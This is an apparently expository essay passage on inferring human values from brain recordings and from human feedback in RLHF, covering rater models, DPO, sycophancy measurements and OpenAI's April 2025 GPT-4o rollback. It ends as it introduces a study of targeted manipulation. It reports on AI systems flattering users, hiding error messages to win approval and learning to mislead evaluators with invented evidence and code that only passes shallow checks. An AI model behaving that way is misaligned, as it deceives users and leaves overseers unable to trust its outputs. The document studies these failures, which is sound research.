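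Other researchers still defend value coding. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Rolls, 2025) describes the region as representing the reward value of tastes, touch and facial expressions. *Heterogeneous value coding in orbitofrontal populations* (Enel, Perkins and Rich, 2021) argues that the mixture of responses is part of how the brain represents value, because it lets neurons combine value with other information. If so, value signals exist, but an observer would need a trained decoder to extract them and would have to decide what to train it on.

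### Wanting and liking

That decision matters because more than one signal in the brain could count as value. The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" a reward, the motivation to pursue it, from "liking" it, the pleasure of having it. In experiments by Berridge and colleagues, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine apparently stopped wanting food, since they no longer sought it and would have starved without help. But they still seemed to like sugar, because they made the facial movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste when it touched their tongues.

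People can also want things they no longer enjoy. Suppose a café customer feels a strong urge for a pastry every morning but gets little pleasure from eating it. A decoder trained on her choices would detect the urge and assign the pastry a high value, while one trained on her ratings after each bite would assign it a low value. Both could be accurate. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that they consider only wanting because they define value through preference. Studies that predict choices from scans are also limited to wanting. A helper that has to decide whether to bring her the pastry needs a normative assumption about which signal counts, or how to weigh it against what she says she wants on reflection.

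### Brain responses as a reward for machines

A machine could also be trained on a person's reactions to what it does. One candidate signal comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. When a person notices a mistake, her own or a machine's, a characteristic change called an error-related potential appears in the EEG within about half a second. Researchers can train a decoder to recognise this response, then give a robot a reward of −1 when the decoder detects it and +1 when it doesn't. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) cites work by Iturrate and colleagues in 2010 as evidence that brain signals can guide reinforcement learning in this way.

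The decoder doesn't have to be very accurate. Let d be the probability that the person registers an action as an error, h the probability that the decoder detects a real error response, and f the probability that it reports one by mistake. The robot's average reward for the action is

1 − 2[f + (h − f)d].

Suppose h is 75% and f is 25%. An action she registers as an error 90% of the time averages −0.4, and one she registers as an error 10% of the time averages 0.4. A perfect decoder would give −0.8 and 0.8. The poor decoder halves the difference between the two actions, so the robot needs more trials, but it still learns which action she objects to. This holds for single actions as long as the decoder is equally reliable for all of them.

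The assumption that an error response means disapproval is more fragile. If the response partly reflects surprise, a robot waiter that finds a better route to a customer's table may be penalised because she didn't expect it. If it spills a little coffee every day, she may stop being surprised, and the penalty will fade although she still minds. Her response may also reflect a mistaken belief, as when the robot correctly avoids a wet floor she hasn't seen. High decoding accuracy would not reveal these problems in a laboratory task where the researchers have told participants which moves are right, because the unexpected moves there are usually also the unwanted ones.

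### Language models and moral judgements

*Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs* describes an attempt to improve language models with brain data. The researchers used existing fMRI recordings of people who read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4. They trained four small language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the stories, and also trained them on ETHICS, a set of questions about everyday morality. They compared these models with models trained on ETHICS alone.

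| Model | Hard questions, ETHICS only | Hard questions, with brain data | Standard questions, ETHICS only | Standard questions, with brain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 52.3% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT large | 52.7% | 53.9% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa large | 65.9% | 61.2% | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| DeBERTa | 59.5% | 54.3% | 64.1% | 56.6% |

(The figures are average accuracies over between 3 and 35 training runs. Guessing would score 50%.)

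Only BERT large did better with brain data, and the improvement was well within the variation between runs. The researchers call the attempt inconclusive, which seems right, because the trained models were generally no better than the original ones at matching brain activity. The training may have failed to transfer anything from the recordings. If so, we can learn little from the result about whether the recordings contain useful information about morality.

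The researchers also hoped to show that brain data would add something to the participants' own ratings, but they did not run the experiments with those ratings. Without that comparison, even a clear improvement might have come from information that participants had already given by pressing a button. A model that learned to reproduce moral judgements from brain activity would also learn people's moral biases, as the researchers acknowledge in their title.

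Donoso proposes a much larger effort but reports no experiments. Donoso argues that everything people write or say comes from brain activity, so recordings could contain information that never shows in their behaviour. Ratings capture only part of how people evaluate something, and Donoso suggests that this is one reason models trained on them remain imperfectly aligned with human values. Because brain data are expensive, Donoso would reserve them for the most valuable steps in training. One method, "reinforcement learning from human brain", would use them to train a model's preferences, and another would use them to guide its step-by-step reasoning.

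The brain plausibly contains more information than a rating does, but a recording captures only some of the brain's activity. The extra information includes habits, moods and distractions as well as values, so someone would still have to decide which parts to reward.

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay made an earlier and more general argument for using neuroscience in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017). They suggested thinking of human values as emotional drives shared with other mammals and elaborated by human reasoning and thousands of years of culture. Research on those drives might help an observer choose a sensible prior over reward functions. The observer would still need to learn how a particular person's drives produce her choices, and which of those drives she would want a machine to serve.

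### What each method still assumes

Reading the brain lets an observer drop some parts of the behavioural model, but each method keeps or adds others.

| Method | What the observer no longer has to model | What it still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices from passive scans | How values become choices in the new situation | The choices used to train the decoder reflect what people want |
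| Reading offer-value neurons | Errors that arise after valuation | The early signal is the value, and later influences are mistakes |
| Using error responses as reward | How the person plans her own actions | The response means disapproval, and her beliefs about the situation are correct |
| Training language models on brain activity | An explicit rule linking values to judgements | The activity carries moral information worth copying |

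None of these methods removes the effect of the person's own learning. Suppose a scanner could perfectly read the expectations of a newcomer who had tried café A five times and café B once. It would show 0.67 for A and 0.20 for B, although both are worth the same to her. An observer with this scanner would not need the choice rule, but treating the readings as her values would be the same mistake as ignoring her learning when inferring her values from her choices alone.

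## Human feedback and the assumed model of the rater

A developer who wants to know what people value in a chatbot's answers doesn't need a scanner. She can show them two answers and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such judgements into a training signal. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe its usual form, which has three steps:

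1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the one she prefers.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Like IRL, the second step infers a reward function from choices and needs a behavioural model, which here describes how a rater's values affect which option she clicks.

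### The choice rule inside the reward model

The usual rule is Boltzmann choice, which with two options depends only on the difference in reward. If outputs 1 and 2 have rewards r₁ and r₂, the rater prefers output 1 with probability

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Developers usually set β to 1, because it only rescales the rewards.

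To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising

loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output)),

with one term for each comparison. Suppose many raters compare the same two outputs, and a share p of them prefer output 1. If d is the difference in reward, r₁ − r₂, the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

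The derivative of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

### A wrong answer that 60% of raters prefer

Suppose a user's question contains a factual mistake. One answer politely agrees with the mistake, the other corrects it, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. The fitted reward is then higher for the wrong answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

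More raters only make this number more precise. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.81. With 10,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.45, and with a million from 0.401 to 0.409. Checking the fit wouldn't reveal the problem either. The fitted model's average loss is 0.67, while a reward model that favoured the correct answer by 0.41 would have a loss of 0.75, so a developer who chose between them by how well they predict raters would reject the one that favours the correct answer.

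Training can also enlarge the majority. Let τ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original behaviour. If the language model can represent any set of probabilities, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / τ).

Suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often. With τ at 1, the trained model gives the agreeable but wrong answer 60% of the time, as often as the raters choose it. With τ at 0.1, the odds of that answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the trained model gives it 98% of the time.

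The value of 0.41 correctly describes the raters' preferences if they knew the truth and preferred agreement anyway, but it has the wrong sign if they wanted the truth and didn't spot the error. The comparisons fit both explanations, just as the walk to the closed café did. A chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. The next section examines it in released systems.

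### Demonstrations and comparisons as one kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that IRL and RLHF can share a single formula. They treat every piece of evidence about values as a choice c from a set of options C. A "grounding function" ψ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for, since only behaviour has a reward. In the simplest version, the probability of a choice is

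P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. Different kinds of evidence correspond to different sets of options and different translations.

| What the person does | Options the observer assumes she had | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two outputs | The two outputs | The output she picks |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything she could have done | What she did |
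| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | The robot stopping where it is, instead of carrying on |
| Praises or scolds a robot | Praise or scolding | What the robot did, instead of what she expected |

With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. When the options are all possible courses of action, it is a form of IRL. A comparison rules out fewer reward functions than a demonstration, because it shows only that the rater preferred one output to another. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best evidence to ask for at first, while comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the framework to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

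Jeon and colleagues justify Boltzmann choice as the least committed assumption about someone who, on average, gets within a fixed distance of the best option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people's mistakes are not just noise around the best choice. For example, the wording of a question can change people's answers, and people misjudge high and low probabilities. This criticism applies to both IRL and RLHF, since both treat people as approximately maximising a reward function. How much harm the assumption does depends on how raters depart from the Boltzmann formula.

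### Raters who judge decisions instead of outcomes

Robots act over many steps, so raters often compare short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the clip's regret, which is the sum over its steps of

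V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

the amount the robot gave up at each step by not taking the best action.

Suppose a delivery robot is several streets from a café and gets a reward of −1 for each street it travels. In one clip it goes two streets towards the café, and in another it goes two streets away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly. But each street in the wrong direction adds two streets to the journey, one out and one back. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4 and the first has none, so the regret model predicts that σ(4), or 98%, of raters will prefer the first.

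An observer that assumes raters add up rewards has to attribute the 98% to something inside the clips. It could infer that a street towards the café is worth 0 and a street away is worth −2. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The mistake is harmless in itself in this example, because the inferred rewards differ from the true ones only by potential shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

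But other rewards fit just as well. Adding 2 to both numbers leaves every comparison between equally long clips the same, since both totals rise equally. A street towards the café is then worth 2 and a street away is worth 0, and a robot planning with these rewards would pace back and forth forever instead of arriving. Knox and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons based on total reward may fail to identify the best policies when a task can end at different times, whereas comparisons based on regret always identify them.

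To find out how real raters judge, researchers trained people online to understand a game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost. The researchers knew the true rewards because they had taught them to the participants. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On new comparisons, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

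Despite this, the inferred rewards could be good enough to act on. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more comparisons, though the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. This is only partly reassuring about misspecification, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without that batch, the total-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

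The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, but a rater who is still learning the game may judge a clip by a mistaken idea of the best route. For chatbots, the difference between the two models rarely matters at present. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most language-model training treats an answer as a single step, so raters have no later behaviour to judge differently. They expect the choice of model to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks.

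### Raters who did not consider every option

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both would infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot correctly assumed that she had noticed only one packet, it would infer nothing about her preferences, because she would have bought that packet whatever they were.

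This can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose 80 of 100 shoppers notice only the flashy packet, and the other 20 notice both and choose the cheap one 90% of the time. On average, 82 shoppers buy the flashy packet. The observer infers that shoppers prefer the flashy packet by ln(82/18), or about 1.5, but those who compared the two prefer the cheap one by ln 9, or about 2.2.

Freedman and colleagues used four simulated grids to test what happens when a robot has a wrong list of the options open to a person. The person demonstrated a route that might cross lava, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and delay. The researchers compared the robot's score with that of a robot that had the correct list. The table shows the average loss caused by the wrong list, so a negative number means that the wrong list helped.

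| Could the person take the best route? | How the robot's list differed from her real options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | It added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | It left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No | It added some | 0.228 |
| No | It left some out and added others | 2.059 |

(Each row covers 24 cases.)

The losses in the top two rows cancel because, if the person would give the same demonstration with either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero when both ways of assigning the two lists are equally likely.

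In the bottom row, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the worse route and adds several shorter ones with less lava, her choice looks like the worst on the list. The robot concludes that she likes lava and long journeys. Such cases were rare but severe. The median loss was zero in every row, while the largest loss in the bottom row was 24.7.

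Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the developer knows which two outputs were on the screen. This is one of their main advantages over demonstrations, where Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer may be wrong about the unseen options. But a rater who reads only the first paragraph of a long answer is in the same position as the shopper. If she picks an answer with a serious error in the fourth paragraph, her choice doesn't show that she considered the error acceptable.

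### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater may have incomplete information. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an AI agent installs software and can add an instruction that hides error messages. An empty log may then mean either that there were no errors or that the agent hid them. The paper represents the rater's guess by a belief function B(s | o), the probability she gives to each possible sequence of events s after seeing the observations o.

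Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to a rater and a failed one −1, and she judges by the average over what she thinks may have happened. If the log shows an error, she scores the installation −1. If the log is empty and she sees a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she scores it

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Two failed installations are equally bad, but under the Bradley–Terry rule the rater prefers one with hidden errors to one with visible errors 86% of the time. She also prefers the failure with hidden errors 57% of the time over a partly working installation that is worth 0.5 and displays an accurate warning. A reward model that treats her choices as judgements of what actually happened gives the agent an incentive to hide errors.

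Raters can learn about such tricks, which brings back the problem of a changing demonstrator. Suppose experience raises this rater's estimate of the chance of a hidden failure to 50%. An empty log is now worth 0 to her, and she prefers the hidden failure to the honest partial success 38% of the time. A developer who pools equal numbers of her early and late comparisons finds that she preferred the hidden failure 48% of the time, and concludes that the two are almost equally good. By her values, which never changed, the honest partial success is worth 1.5 more. Her new suspicion also lowers her score for every installation that really succeeded, because its log looks the same as that of a hidden failure.

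A developer who knew what the rater believed at each stage could correct for those beliefs. The developer would then need a model of what the rater believes and how she learns, instead of assuming that she sees everything, and that model could also be wrong.

### Many raters, one reward function

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model. When 60% of raters prefer one output to another, the formula implies a typical rater who mildly prefers it and chooses with some noise. Two groups with firm, opposite views could produce the same figure, and comparisons of this one pair fit both cases equally well.

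With three or more outputs, pooling can change which one ranks first. Suppose raters compare three answers to a medical question: one technical, one plain, and one plain but padded. Doctors make up 60% of the raters and always rank the answers, from best to worst, as technical, plain, padded. The other 40% are patients, who always rank them plain, padded, technical.

| Pair | Share preferring the one named first |
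|---|---|
| Technical against plain | 60% |
| Technical against padded | 60% |
| Plain against padded | 100% |

If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the best-fitting rewards must predict each answer's total wins correctly. The answer with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward, as in the Borda count voting rule. The technical answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the plain one wins 70%, so the fitted rewards put the plain answer ahead by about 0.3, although most raters prefer the technical one. If the developer had compared only those two, the technical answer would have led by 0.41.

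The order thus depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to show. A reward model that doesn't know who is asking can give each answer only one number, so neither result reflects that doctors and patients want different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise pooling for ignoring how much people's values differ. They add that pooling conflates two kinds of judgement, because a rater who applies a guideline about harmlessness isn't reporting what she prefers all things considered.

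### When the language model cannot represent the preferences

Even raters who follow the Bradley–Terry rule perfectly do not guarantee the right result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons in one step. It relies on the formula for the best policy. Turned round, that formula gives each answer an implied reward of

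τ × log(new probability / original probability),

plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied rewards fit the comparisons.

The derivation assumes that the language model can give every answer any probability. Real models have far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others too. Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO then finds the implied rewards closest to the true ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often raters compared it. The resulting model can be worse than it was before DPO training.

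Their example has three answers, whose true rewards amount to 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1.

Training starts with θ at 0, so all three answers are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more common and the second, which is the best, less common. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Raters usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which settles close to 1 when τ is 1. The probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons had been between the first and second answers, the probability of the best answer would have risen to about 51%.

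The fault here is in the observer's list of possible reward functions, not in the assumed rater. The list leaves out the true reward function, as it did for the robot waiter whose model of a drink included only its price and volume. Gopalan and colleagues show that the usual two-stage method can't reduce the average reward in this way, but they assume that the first stage learns the true reward accurately. A reward model that was too simple could have a similar fault.

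The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds adjustable numbers for the answers in the training data, so that the language model alone no longer has to account for all the preferences. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a general set of preferences and tested on exam questions in many subjects. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This is a large improvement, but exam scores measure correct answers, so the test doesn't show that the model learned more about what raters value.

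### What comparisons assume that demonstrations do not

Comparisons let an observer drop several assumptions that make IRL fragile. A customer who can't make a decent espresso can still say which of two tastes better, and the woman who put off her paper until the last day could still say that a finished paper is better than an unfinished one.

| What the observer assumes | IRL from demonstrations | RLHF from comparisons |
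|---|---|---|
| The person plans and acts fairly well | Yes | No |
| The observer knows what else she could have done | Yes, by guessing | Yes, but it chose the options |
| The observer knows how she discounts the future | Yes | Not for single answers |
| She understands what each option would bring | Yes | Yes |
| She tends to pick what she values more | Yes | Yes |
| One reward function explains the data | Usually for one person | Usually for many people |

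Comparisons also remove one effect of learning. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people praised or scolded a robot depending on whether it did better than they expected. Suppose a rater gets used to good answers as the café newcomer got used to good coffee, so that her prediction error falls from 1 for the first answer to 0.13 for the tenth. If the Boltzmann rule with an inverse temperature of 2 describes her ratings, the probability of a thumbs-up drops from 88% to 57%, although the answers are equally good. When she compares two answers, she subtracts the same expectation from both, so the expectation cancels out.

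The rater's beliefs about the answers do not cancel out. If she has learned from experience that answers with many references are usually reliable, she will favour them until she discovers that some of the references are false. An observer has to know about this belief to tell whether she values the references themselves or the truth. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also applies to clicks, so the developer can rule out the sign-flipped account only by assuming that raters tend to click on what they prefer.

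### The case for feedback

Supporters of RLHF can reasonably argue that it doesn't need a perfect model of the rater. In narrow tasks, people usually know what they want and can see whether they got it. Christiano accepted simple error models for such tasks, and the van experiment supports him. Its model described raters poorly but still led to near-optimal driving once it had enough well-chosen comparisons. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning in narrow contexts where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

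Developers can also keep collecting comparisons from raters as training proceeds. If a reward model overrates some strange kind of answer, training makes that answer more common, and raters will see it in the next round and reject it. IRL from a fixed set of demonstrations can't correct errors this way. New comparisons focus the evidence on the system's current behaviour, where errors in the reward model do the most damage.

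A third option is to change how raters answer instead of changing the model of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the van game, without changing its rewards. When the screen displayed each clip's total reward or regret, raters' choices moved significantly towards the measure they saw. In practice a developer doesn't know the true rewards and can't display them, so the researchers also tested training the raters and rewording the question.

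| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Choices moved towards total reward | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the measure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to use it in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to use it, then tested them in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

For the reworded question, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making. Fatigue may explain the failure in the third row, because calculating regret is hard and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

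Getting raters to fit the model did not always lead to better inferred rewards. People who learned to judge by total reward in the same game did so more consistently, but the rewards inferred from their choices were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to the total-reward model's failure to identify the best policies. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question reworded to make people consider where the van ended up moved them significantly towards judging its decisions instead. These results show that training can work, but with nine or ten people in each group, they give only a rough idea of how well.

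A rater's answer also depends on how someone asks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. A developer who reads those answers as ordinary preferences has misunderstood what the raters were trying to do.

### Tasks that raters cannot judge

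All three defences require the rater to recognise a good output. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the rewards before asking for comparisons, and the participants could see the whole route. But someone who compares two long computer programs may have no practical way to find the flaw in one of them. Her choice then depends on signs of quality, such as clear comments or a confident summary, and the reward model learns to reward those signs.

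More rater training helps if someone knows which signs are misleading and can teach raters to ignore them. Collecting new comparisons helps if the fault becomes visible once it is common. Neither condition holds for an error that the trainers also miss and that looks the same in every round. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt reward learning in broad tasks because people often haven't settled how to trade one value against another, and their preferences change with the context. There may therefore be no fixed reward function for a better-informed rater to report.

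In the example of the agreeable answer, a developer could hire raters who know the subject, and the majority might then prefer the other answer. But if the best available raters still miss the mistake 60% of the time, each new round of comparisons will again produce a gap of 0.41.

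## What deployed systems trained on human feedback show

If raters prefer answers that agree with a user's mistakes, the reward model fitted to their choices will reward sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five released assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants often praised an argument, poem or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answers. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

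### What raters and reward models preferred in 2023

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used a regression on those features to predict the workers' choices. The regression was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

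In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred an answer that agreed with the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Differences in polish may explain much of the 95% result, because people wrote the brief corrections, while the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a similar reward model.

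Paid workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves. The flattery was aimed at an imaginary user rather than at them, so their errors probably came from failing to tell which answer was true.

### Measurements from 2026

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used an AI grader to score answers in three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, workers chose between answers as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment recruited raters in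 five countries to study how values differ.

| Data set | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

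(Gaps are in percentage points. In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed equally.)

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback contains only a weak preference for agreement, often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. This qualifies the earlier result on HH-RLHF, because the 2023 regression used one fixed effect for agreement whether the user was right or wrong, so it couldn't show where raters rewarded it. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is large, and those raters were judging answers to their own prompts.

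The same study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

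Some recent models are still sycophantic, but current training doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy. The AI grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time in two checks. The test used invented users and deliberately difficult messages, so the measured rates of sycophancy don't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, when 500 million people were using the service each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

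OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described the training. ChatGPT learns from several reward signals, including whether its answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

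Invented numbers show how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 2 points above a correction. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the correction wins by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

Agreement loses by 0.1 when the ratings carry 30% of the weight, but wins by 0.2 when they carry 40%. If the weight started at 20%, two changes that each added ten percentage points would pass when tested separately, and the model would become sycophantic only when OpenAI combined them.

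The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched because the other results were good. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users reward agreement, such a trial will make a sycophantic model look like an improvement.

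The change in behaviour and the withdrawal are well established. The explanation for the change comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and qualified it with words such as "likely". Neither of OpenAI's statements reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. Outsiders can't run one without the model and the ratings, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode draws on publicly reported information. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

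### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they may never notice a well-hidden error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to spot. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

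| Task | Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the checks evaluators tended to try. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, they became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

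A later review of the code weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the question task were never given the stories. The answering model received only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

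In a rerun of the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When the stories were shortened again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had done so in a reproduction of the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the reasoning step must explain part of the difference in results.

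Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The original researchers replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. Evaluators in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers after training, so it still shows what can happen when a reward model can't check the facts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The rerun supports the defenders of RLHF, because a reward model based on ordinary people's preferences improved accuracy once it had the relevant text.

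### Models that single out susceptible users

A model usually has little information about its paid raters, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model uses that information. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The simulated users asked for therapy, help with bookings, advice about risky choices or answers to political questions.

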